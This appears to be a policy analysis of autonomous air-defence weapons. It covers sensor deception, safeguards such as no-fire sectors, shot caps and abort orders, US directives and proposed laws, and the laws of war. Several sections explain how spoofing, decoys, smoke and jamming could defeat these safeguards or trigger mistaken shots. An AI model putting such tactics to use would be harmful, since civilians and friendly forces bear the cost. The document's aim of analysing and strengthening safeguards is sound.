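The objection is sound if the supervisor could not have known or acted in time, but weak if the supervisor ignored a clear warning for ten minutes. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what the screen showed, what other information was available and how long the stop control would still have worked.

### From control to command

Diplomats and researchers have discussed "meaningful human control" as a standard for autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on what it requires. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "control" assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage their every action. In their view, the human role moves from control to command as machines become more capable, and keeping the old standard would give up military advantages.

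The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. In the Australian doctrine that the proposal uses, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armed forces also practise "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose how to achieve that result.

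For an air defence, this would mean judging the human role mainly by a commander's advance decisions about what to protect, where the weapon may fire and how much risk to accept. This resembles The Cove's "human starts the loop", and it describes an Aegis crew in automatic mode more accurately than saying that somebody controls each shot. It could also help with the blame problem, because the commander who chose the settings would be accountable instead of an operator with two seconds to react.

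The comparison with human subordinates is less convincing. Mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the purpose. A gunner ordered to protect the ship knows not to shoot down the ship's own helicopter, even if nobody wrote that exception into the orders. Phalanx has no such understanding and will apply its speed limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They assess whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context.

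Sensor deception widens the gap between a human subordinate and an autonomous weapon. A good subordinate who receives a strange report may doubt it, ask for confirmation or decide that the situation no longer fits the commander's orders. A weapon can respond similarly only if its designers have built in a check that detects the problem. Requiring human command instead of human control does not add that check or give the supervisor separate evidence or more time.

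The new phrase would therefore need its own test of meaningful command. A reasonable test would require the commander to know how the weapon could be fooled, to be able to foresee what would enter its area, and to have a reliable way to suspend it when conditions changed. Without such a test, an armed force could meet the standard by having someone sign off on the settings, much as Hawley says it once did by having someone merely present at the console.

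## What protects people when no supervisor can react in time?

If a weapon fires before a supervisor can veto the shot, people's safety depends on precautions that its commander and designers took beforehand. These can confine the weapon to certain places or times, make it check its evidence, or allow the shot to be aborted after launch. A clever enough deception can get past any of these precautions, and most of them also let some real attacks through.

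### Limits on area, time and target

The simplest precaution is to restrict where and for how long the weapon may attack, and what class of object it may target. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, recommends all three restrictions and suggests using autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. Tighter limits mean fewer harmless objects could match the "target profile", the term ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* uses for the general description that triggers a strike.

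Suppose a harmless object that matches the target profile crosses a patch of sky once every 50 hours on average. A weapon active there for one hour has a 2 percent chance of encountering one, and a weapon active for ten hours has an 18 percent chance. Shortening the active period reduces this risk, but the weapon protects nobody while it is off.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get more input from an operator. Scharre (2023) points out that the original directive limited only time.

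A time limit is harder to defeat by deception than a geographic limit. A weapon can measure time with an internal clock, but it often needs satellite navigation to determine its position, and an enemy can fake the satellite signals. A designer can also use the clock to enforce a rough area limit. In still air, a drone that flies at 50 metres per second and shuts down after ten minutes can't get more than 30 kilometres from its launch point, even if its navigation receiver gives a false position.

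Limits on target class are much weaker against deception, because the weapon identifies the class using the same sensors the enemy is trying to fool. Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq in 2003, yet they shot down two jets after mistaking them for missiles.

### Sectors where the weapon may not fire

A no-fire sector is a direction or a block of airspace into which the weapon can't shoot, whatever its sensors report. On a fixed gun, it can be a metal stop that keeps the barrel from turning too far, even if the gun is following a false track. This protects things whose location people already know, such as a hospital or a parked aircraft, without requiring the weapon to identify anything.

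The firing sector has to allow for where the shot may end up as well as where the target is. USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff and hit a battleship beyond it. Missiles with their own seekers are harder to contain than bullets because they can turn towards something else after launch.

An enemy who learns where the no-fire sector is can attack through it. A 30-degree sector covers only a twelfth of the horizon, but every missile in a raid might come from that direction. On a ship or vehicle, applying the limit also depends on the weapon's position and heading, so false navigation data could shift the sector away from what it is supposed to protect.

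### Airspace coordination and IFF

A defence makes fewer mistakes if harmless aircraft stay out of its way. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) describes a "base defense zone", the airspace within reach of a base's short-range weapons, with set procedures for entry, exit and identification. The U.S. civil aviation authority has set up prohibited areas over the submarine bases at Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington State. It says they reduce low flights over the bases and make potentially hostile aircraft easier to identify.

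These rules keep harmless aircraft out of the zone, so a larger share of the remaining tracks are hostile and an alarm is more likely to be right, even though the sensors are no better. But the same rules make a forged track more convincing, because no harmless aircraft is supposed to be there. An enemy could also falsify an airliner's satellite navigation so that the plane strays into the zone while its pilots believe they are outside it.

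IFF helps protect friendly aircraft that do enter the zone. GAO (2001), the audit office of the US Congress, described query systems that sort a target as "friendly" or "unknown", which means they can't confirm an enemy. The newer, encrypted Mode 5 can't either. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, it identifies friendly platforms that carry a transponder, and recognising enemies and neutrals will require other techniques as well.

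American forces use three settings to control how a crew treats unknown aircraft. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Jamming an aircraft's IFF reply is therefore most dangerous under weapons free, but the stricter settings give a real attacker more time to get close.

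The U.S. Air Force warns that inside the United States, coordinating with local, state and federal agencies may delay the response to an attack unless commanders plan for it. If they settle the procedures in advance, the operator doesn't have to spend the last few seconds on them.

### Agreement between different kinds of sensor

If an enemy transmitter creates a false radar track, a heat camera should show empty sky at that spot, and a weapon that requires both sensors to detect the target will hold fire. A second radar would help much less, because the same transmission might fool it too.

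A physical decoy with the right radar echo and heat can still fool both sensors. An attacker can also use a cheaper method, blinding the camera with smoke and hoping the weapon falls back on its radar. Designers may want this fallback because fog also blinds cameras and the base still needs protection in bad weather.

The weapon therefore has to tell whether its camera shows no target because the sky is empty or because the view is obscured. An image with no target is strong evidence against a radar track on a clear day, but almost no evidence in fog. A weapon that holds fire in both cases is hard to trick but useless in fog. If it ignores the camera in both cases, the camera gives no protection against false radar tracks.

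### Asking a person when the evidence conflicts

A weapon that normally fires by itself can switch to requiring human approval when its inputs disagree. This brings in a supervisor when a person is most likely to help, because the disagreement is a visible sign that something may be wrong. It does not protect against a forgery that fools every sensor, because the inputs then agree.

The weapon also needs a default for when the operator has no time to answer. If the default is to hold fire, an enemy could stop the weapon from firing during a real attack by jamming one sensor and making its sensors disagree. A commander could set the default by location, so that the weapon holds fire near an airline route and fires over open sea.

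### Stop orders and continuing permission

Jamming can block a stop order, but a weapon that needs continuing permission stops when it loses the link. ICRC (2019) notes that standards for civilian machines such as industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them, or a fail-safe design. These standards are only a partial guide for weapons, because a robot arm is usually safe when it stops, while a missile defence that stops during an attack may endanger the people it protects.

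Suppose a command post sends a weapon permission to fire that lasts 60 seconds, and renews it every 20. If ordinary interference destroys one message in ten, independently of the others, three in a row will fail only once in 1,000 times, so the weapon will rarely switch off by accident. If a jammer blocks every message, the weapon stops within a minute. But a weapon that fires every ten seconds could still attack about six times before the permission runs out. Shorter permissions would reduce that number but also make it easier for an enemy to shut down the defence with brief jamming.

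An enemy might also try to forge a permission or replay an old one, so each message needs a cryptographic signature and a time stamp. A cable between the command post and a weapon on the same base removes most of the risk from jamming, but a drone searching for targets far away usually depends on radio.

A cap on shots works similarly, except that the permission runs out after a set number of shots. It can't prevent the first mistaken shot, but it limits the damage if the mistake repeats. With a cap of two shots, the faulty weapon that attacked a harmless object every 30 seconds would have stopped after two attacks, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

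An enemy can use up the cap by sending cheap decoys ahead of the real attack, so the commander has to set it above the number of objects expected in a raid. A low cap would have been reasonable in Iraq in 2003, where Patriot faced few missiles, but it would leave the defenders exposed in a raid by hundreds of drones.

Some missile defences already require permission from a higher authority. US joint doctrine, *JP 3-01*, generally delegates the authority to engage missiles to the lowest practical level. The one exception is the defence of the United States itself against ballistic missiles, which requires positive direction under authority delegated by the President. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which leaves more time to seek permission than a warship has when a missile appears over the horizon.

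### Calling off an interceptor in flight

An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second needs 20 seconds to reach a point 18 kilometres away. During that time, somebody may learn that the target is friendly, or a sensor may lose a false track. The Army board that reviewed Nathan White's death thought the tactical director should have called off the missile while it was in flight.

Some naval missiles steer by the reflection of a radar beam that the ship must keep on the target, so the crew can make them miss by switching off the beam. To stop a missile that has its own seeker, the crew has to send it a radio order, which an enemy can jam, and they can't stop a gun's bullets at all after firing.

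If the target was real, calling off the interceptor wastes a shot and perhaps the last chance to stop the attack. The interceptor also has to come down somewhere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give effective missile defence priority over limiting debris, because failing to intercept a missile will probably do more harm. But if the track is false, there is no missile to stop, so the defenders lose nothing by holding back, and any damage comes from their own interceptor.

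### A false track beside an airliner's route

Suppose an air base has a short-range missile launcher, and an airliner is descending along its usual route 10 kilometres to the east. An enemy transmitter makes the base's radar report a nonexistent missile. The false track appears 9 kilometres from the base, between it and the airliner, and approaches the base at 300 metres per second (all figures are invented).

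The launcher has to fire before the track comes within 4.5 kilometres, which leaves 15 seconds. The radar takes 6 seconds to form a track and the launcher needs 4 to respond, so the operator has 5. If an interceptor launches, there will be nothing at the expected point, and its seeker may then lock on to the airliner beyond, much as Hawley believes happened to White's jet.

A limit on target class would not stop this launch, because the track looks like a missile. The base defence zone would not stop it either, because the track is somewhere no aircraft should be. The airliner's transponder doesn't help, because the weapon is aiming at a different track.

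| Order | Safeguard | What it does here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No-fire sector around the route | The launcher can't fire to the east | The commander has left the sector open because real missiles might use it |
| 2 | Agreement with a heat camera | The camera finds empty sky, so the launcher doesn't fire automatically | Fog or smoke blinds the camera and the launcher relies on radar alone |
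| 3 | Human approval after a conflict | The operator has less than 5 seconds, and the launcher holds fire if there is no answer | The operator trusts the radar's label and approves |
| 4 | Order to abort in flight | The operator has up to 10 seconds to call off the interceptor | Jamming blocks the order, or nobody realises the mistake |
| 5 | Limit on flight time | The interceptor destroys itself after 10 seconds, about 6 km from the base | The commander has set a longer limit to get more range |
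| 6 | Cap on shots | The launcher stops after two interceptors | A person renews the permission without finding the fault |

The no-fire sector is the first protection. If the commander has left that sector open to fire, the camera check comes next. If the camera check also fails, the airliner's best protection is probably the limit on flight time, which destroys the interceptor 4 kilometres short of the route. This limit works without an operator, a link or a correct identification. The cap on shots takes effect too late to protect the airliner from the first interceptor.

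Forging a radar signal would not defeat the sector limit, the camera or the timer. The enemy would also need smoke or bad weather to block the camera's view, and even then the interceptor would reach the route only if someone had set the timer too long.

These precautions would weaken the base's defence against a real missile on the same path. The camera would detect the missile's heat and confirm the radar track, which would take perhaps a second or two. The limit on flight time would make no difference, because the interceptor would meet the missile about 3 kilometres from the base. But the no-fire sector would let the missile through. The base could cover that gap with a gun whose rounds fall well short of the airliner's route, so the gun couldn't hit the airliner even if it also fired at the false track.

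### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Commanders can rely on these precautions only if somebody has tried hard to defeat them. The Department of Defense wants tests to show that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test with a fixed set of decoys doesn't include an adaptive adversary, because nobody changes the decoys when they fail.

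Suppose a weapon correctly rejects 95 percent of known decoys. An enemy then builds 50 new designs, each with an independent 5 percent chance of fooling it. The chance that at least one will work is 92 percent. The enemy can discard the rest and use the successful design in every attack, so a weapon that passed 95 percent of its tests may fail almost every time in war. The 5 percent figure may also be too low for new designs, since the developers could not have trained the software on them.

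In the umbrella experiments with camera drones, PercepGuard missed almost every attack after the researchers redesigned the pattern, which shows how quickly a test result can become outdated.

A better test would give the weapon to a separate team and let the team see which tricks fail and try again. The most useful results would be how many attempts the team needed and what it had to know about the weapon. If the team first succeeded after three attempts with no inside knowledge, the defence would be weak. The test would still depend on the team's imagination, and an enemy who had captured one of the weapons might do better.

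Scharre notes that the original directive said testing should "ensure" the required performance, while the 2023 version says testing should "provide sufficient confidence". He calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no series of tests can rule out a trick that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

### Retesting after a software change

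A small software change can affect parts of the weapon that nobody meant to alter. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to confirm, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible, that a change has not weakened any critical safety features. Testers also have to look for new "operating states", which are conditions the system can be in, such as standby or ready to fire.

The "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move from one state to another. If a launcher can be off, on standby, ready or firing, there are 12 possible moves between states, some of which the software should forbid. If an update adds a fifth state, "camera unavailable", there are 20. Someone then has to check what happens if the camera fails while the launcher is on standby, and whether the camera's recovery could trigger a shot. In Hawley's account, the shot that killed White followed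 a transition from standby to ready.

Testers must examine how the weapon behaves in each new or changed state. The Pentagon's test office decides when a change to the matrix requires retesting the whole system in realistic conditions.

Learned recognition makes this harder because an update can change the software's judgements without adding any states, so testers need to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones. The department also requires testing to confirm that developers can reprogram AI quickly with new data. If the enemy changes its decoys every week and a full retest takes a month, commanders have to choose between an outdated model that has been fully tested and a current one that hasn't. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the no-fire sectors, timers and shot caps in separate software that updates to the recognition model can't alter.

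### Certification before purchase

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require military AI systems to pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A developer would have to show that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. The developer would also supply a "model card", a standard document describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the developer has validated the system, the system's known failures, and the uses it is unsuitable for.

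ARI argues that a weapon's design largely determines whether people can supervise it, so checks after purchase come too late. It gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software, whose early training images came from the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Maven was of little use for monitoring refugee movements there until its training data included satellite images of Ukraine. Commanders could have learned of this gap beforehand from a model card that listed it.

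The card would be particularly useful for setting limits on area and target class, because a commander can't choose sensible limits without knowing where the software becomes unreliable. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and the card could also help with that concern.

But a certificate applies only to the tested version. Unless each important update triggers another review, it may be a poor guide to the software in use a year later. A list of known failures also can't include decoys that no one has invented yet. The list would be valuable to an enemy, so the armed forces would have to keep much of it secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the standards were rigorous.

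ARI is right that learned software fails less predictably than written rules. However, both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 involved a system with written rules. A card stating that a descending jet could meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado. There is a good case for requiring the same card for every weapon that can fire by itself.

### A five-second minimum

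ARI also wants a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, but they would have to notify Congress. Defences that must act without delay would be exempt.

The choice of five seconds rests partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, drivers need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of their situation, and their understanding improves until about seven. This is reasonable evidence that a one-second veto is worthless, but weaker evidence that five seconds is enough, because a driver looks directly at the road, while a supervisor may be looking at a forged track.

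ARI takes its upper limit from research on combat identification, in which soldiers identified targets less effectively when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. That finding concerns outdated information, so it doesn't show that taking ten seconds to decide is harmful if the information stays current.

The historical example is also doubtful. ARI says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had far more time than the proposed minimum and still fired.

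The exemptions would cover many of the weapons that now fire without approval. ARI lists vehicle defences such as Trophy, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and other systems that intercept incoming munitions. Exempting them is sensible, since a rocket may arrive in less than five seconds. But if the exemption depends on how the weapon classifies its target, a deception can trigger the exemption. Patriot classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the minimum might not have applied.

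The main objection is that a fixed delay favours a faster enemy. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum will be a disadvantage if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. It replies that the waivers and exemptions would deal with urgent cases, and that American systems already operate with delays. The point about existing delays holds only if the five seconds overlap with one of them, such as the time a launcher takes to turn. Otherwise the five seconds slow the response further.

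How much the delay matters depends on the engagement. In five seconds, a missile at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres, and one at 850 metres per second covers more than 4. A ship with a veto window of 20 seconds can wait that long, although it may lose the chance of a second shot. When two armed drones detect each other at the same moment, the one that has to wait five seconds will probably lose. A commander who expects to meet such drones would want a waiver for every mission, so waivers could become normal practice.

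The proposal also has to specify what happens when several targets appear at once. If 20 recommendations arrive together and share the same five seconds, the operator has a quarter of a second for each. If the operator gets five seconds for each in turn, the last target waits 100 seconds. ARI wants human approval to be the default, but a pause alone doesn't guarantee that, so the law would also have to state whether the weapon may fire if nobody answers in time.

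Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further and suggests that autonomous weapons may need to operate at human speed. This is realistic for a drone searching for vehicles over several hours, where a five-second minimum is arguably far too short. It would not work for a gun defending a ship against a missile that is seconds away. For that gun, regulators would do better to require a sensible no-fire sector and a second kind of sensor.

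## What do military and international rules require?

The United States allows its armed forces to build and use weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval, under conditions set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The directive covers armed vehicles and guided weapons that can choose their own targets. It excludes mines, so it probably would not cover Captor, the Navy's seabed torpedo launcher, today.

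### Conditions for every weapon

The vaguest condition requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees that human judgement is essential for obeying the laws of war, but criticises the Pentagon for copying the phrase from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. The phrase allows very little human involvement in a single shot. For example, a Phalanx crew exercises its judgement when it switches the gun to automatic mode, perhaps hours before a target appears.

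Other conditions are more concrete and matter more for a weapon that an enemy may deceive. The directive requires designers to make any AI in the weapon resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing", in addition to the rules on testing against adaptive enemies and on breaking off an engagement that leaves its set limits. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, and give clear feedback on the system's status.

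The rules about controls address mistakes that have led to shootdowns. In Hawley's account of Nathan White's death, the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that the computer would then fire. The sailors on USS Gettysburg did not know which of their identification functions were working.

The directive sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks and no minimum veto window. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't include any. Two weapons with very different error rates could therefore both comply.

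### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Each time, the three include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before development, the officials check that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to anything other than the target. Before fielding, they check that its tests covered possible enemy actions and that somebody is watching for changes in its surroundings or input data that could make it fail. A modified weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those the officials considered before.

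Most of the defences described so far avoid this review. The main exemption applies if:

- an operator supervises the weapon and can end its engagements;
- its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment, not people;
- it defends an installation with personnel, or a vehicle or ship with people on board;
- it is meant to intercept attacks that are "time-critical" or that would saturate the defence.

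Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that existing reviews are enough to keep such defences safe. This is plausible for a gun that ships have carried since 1980, but less convincing for Patriot, which would probably have qualified for the exemption when it shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The exemption's restriction to equipment targets would not have excluded the jets, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts even crewed aircraft as materiel.

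The exemption also covers networked defences with weapons located away from the base they protect. Scharre and Horowitz had argued that supervised defences were safer because their operators could physically disable them. An operator who reaches the weapon only through a network can't do that, and an enemy may be able to jam the connection.

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships against materiel targets. It doesn't require the attack to be sudden or large. The Pentagon therefore allows a weapon protecting a drone to skip the senior review when the exemption for protecting people might not apply.

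An exempt weapon must still meet the general conditions on human judgement, testing and controls. Officials must document why the exemption applies, and a commander can't later use the weapon for something outside the exemptions without senior approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The testing rules aren't mentioned in the waiver clause, so a weapon that skips the review would still have to pass its tests. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, reproduces a legislative provision requiring notice of such waivers.

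### No ban, and no general human-in-the-loop rule

The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not contain the words "human in the loop." Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, says his colleagues left those words out on purpose. He also says that people misread the original directive. Some campaigners thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. Separately, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

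He wants officials to stop talking about the loop and to emphasise the human judgement that comes before a weapon is used. In his example, an uncrewed aircraft authorised to attack enemy bombers finds them and launches missiles without further human approval. The commander who approved the mission has supplied the human judgement and is responsible for the result.

This account fits how armed forces already use many weapons, including missiles that nobody can recall after launch. But it makes the requirement easy to meet, because somebody always decides to send the weapon. If the enemy then fools the weapon with a decoy, the earlier decision offers no protection unless the commander knew this could happen and allowed for it.

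Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well. He therefore expects an autonomous tank to need more human oversight than a weapon used in a cleaner setting. Decoys and jamming can make even an empty stretch of sea less clean than a commander expected.

### The update due in September

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December. It may have revised the directive without releasing it, but the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

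The White House memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a weapon facing tricks that its developers never saw.

The definition of controllability is weaker, requiring the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor who can switch off a gun only after its first wrong shot could satisfy this definition. The order to update the directive calls for AI that respects the chain of command but does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it neither protects that phrase nor requires the Pentagon to remove it.

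In September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to reach its first operational stage by October 2027. They say Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

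A survey by the congressional auditors at GAO suggests that faster adoption of AI could strain the existing safeguards. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO questioned officials from ten AI projects, including weapons that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon had filled only three of ten authorised posts in the division that helps teach these principles. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show reliably how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

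### A doctrine for machines that act first

The U.S. military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. It also states that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's account of the unpublished document, republished by NDTV.

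The doctrine also warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. It adds material on reducing harm to civilians. Because it describes possible future systems, it is evidence of the direction military planners expect to take, but it doesn't by itself authorise a particular weapon.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If "AI" includes any software that classifies a target, the second claim is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which selects and strikes targets on its own in automatic mode. The official may have meant only newer systems that learn from data. In that case, the assurance would not cover software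 that follows written rules, such as those that caused the Patriot errors.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

In the autumn, Hegseth ordered quicker approval of weapons against drones. The memo concerns purchases and permissions, and covers jammers as well as guns and missiles. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official press release, lists the main changes:

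- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk.
- If they reject a request, they must give written reasons to a central task force.
- If they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

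*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of the guidance by 10 November. The memo leaves the rules for using the weapons unchanged.

There is a good argument for it. A base without a working defence is also in danger, and officials learn little from repeating an identical test. But it is hard to decide what counts as a material change. If an enemy builds a decoy that fools a particular radar, the old safety review may no longer be a good guide, even though the weapon, its configuration and its use haven't changed. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing, so officials could treat a new decoy as a material change, though the press release doesn't make clear whether it counts as one.

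The memo also requires an official who says no to explain the decision in writing, while the press release describes no such requirement for an official who says yes. This should reduce needless refusals, but it may also discourage a safety engineer from acting on a vague but correct suspicion.

### What Congress has and hasn't done

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of the directive into law, adding more specific rules on supervision and termination. Liang reports that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so the bill is meant to regulate both without discouraging their use. The bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

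One of the bill's most useful provisions would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could include shots fired at false tracks that hit nothing, since these may reveal the same weakness as a fatal mistake. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

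None of these provisions, which are part of the annual defence bill, appeared to be law by early December. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time".

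Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says that Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January. The committee's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced, so the text has a good chance of returning if the current bill fails. The House and Senate would still have to agree on it. Only the Senate committee's bill would create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

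### Can a company refuse?

Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not reject such weapons on principle.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on access to the models for all lawful purposes. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do now than about who should set the limits. American policy permits autonomous weapons, so access for "all lawful purposes" would let the Pentagon use the models in such weapons if it changed its mind.

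The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both decisions were preliminary, and neither court determined whether Claude was safe enough to use in a weapon.

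NSPM-11 later made the government's position general policy. The White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

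The government's concern is reasonable. A ship's crew should not have to worry that a supplier will switch off its defences during a battle, and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. But refusing to sell a product for a use the company considers unsafe is different from disabling a weapon already in service. The developer may also know more than the buyer about how its software fails. A rule against remote shutdown would protect the crew without requiring the developer to approve every use in advance.

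Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire according to rules that predate models like Claude, so Anthropic's refusal has no direct effect on them. It matters more for future weapons that might use a general-purpose model to interpret a scene or choose among targets.

### The laws of war when a sensor lies

The laws of war apply to every attack and have no special rule for autonomous weapons. An "attack" includes violence in defence, so the laws also cover a gun that shoots down a missile. The fullest statement of these laws is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but accepts that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind its forces.

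| Principle | What it requires | The difficulty when an enemy deceives the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objects | The weapon may identify an airliner as a missile |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The missile may not exist, but the debris from the interceptor does |
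| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that proves to be mistaken | The weapon may have no independent evidence, and its supervisor may have no time |

An incoming missile is one of the clearest military targets, so a defence that fires only at missiles easily satisfies the rule of distinction if it identifies them correctly. But a weapon whose sensors are deceived can attack civilians even though everyone involved meant to obey the law. Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what an inquiry discovers later, so a mistaken shot is not automatically a violation.

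This makes the commander's preparation very important. Suppose a new type of decoy causes a battery to fire towards an airliner's route. The commander may have had no way to foresee this. If it happens again a week later with the same settings, it is much harder to argue that the commander took all feasible precautions, because a no-fire sector or a second sensor would by then have been an obvious step.

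What is "feasible" also depends on the situation. A crew with 20 seconds to decide can't call an airline, but it could have obtained the flight schedule that morning. If nobody will have time to verify a target after the weapon detects it, most of the verification has to happen beforehand, through the choice of where and when to use the weapon and which settings to use. A commander who can't verify enough beforehand may have to leave automatic mode off.

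Proportionality needs similar planning. The Phalanx has no rule for weighing the harm from falling rounds against the value of stopping a missile, so a person has to estimate that balance for the whole period when the gun is active. This is usually easy over open sea. Near a town, the commander has to consider the harm from interceptors fired at false targets as well as real ones. Proportionality doesn't excuse shooting down an airliner by mistake, because the airliner was the object of the attack and its passengers were not incidental casualties.

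These principles exist mainly to protect civilians and offer limited help to friendly forces. An armed force can fully obey the laws of war and still have a defence that endangers its own pilots. The loss of the British Tornado therefore raised questions about safety rules and discipline more than about war crimes.

### Lawful and unlawful deception

The side that deceives the sensor also has legal duties, but decoys, camouflage and false signals are generally lawful "ruses of war". Russia's Gerbera decoys over Ukraine and the painted bombers at Engels-2 are ordinary examples, whether or not the attacks they support are lawful.

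Deception is unlawful *perfidy* if a fighter invites an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, then betrays that belief to kill or injure. A likely example is an attack aircraft transmitting an airliner's identification code to get within range. The rule is practical because defenders have less reason to trust a real airliner's code if attackers imitate airliners.

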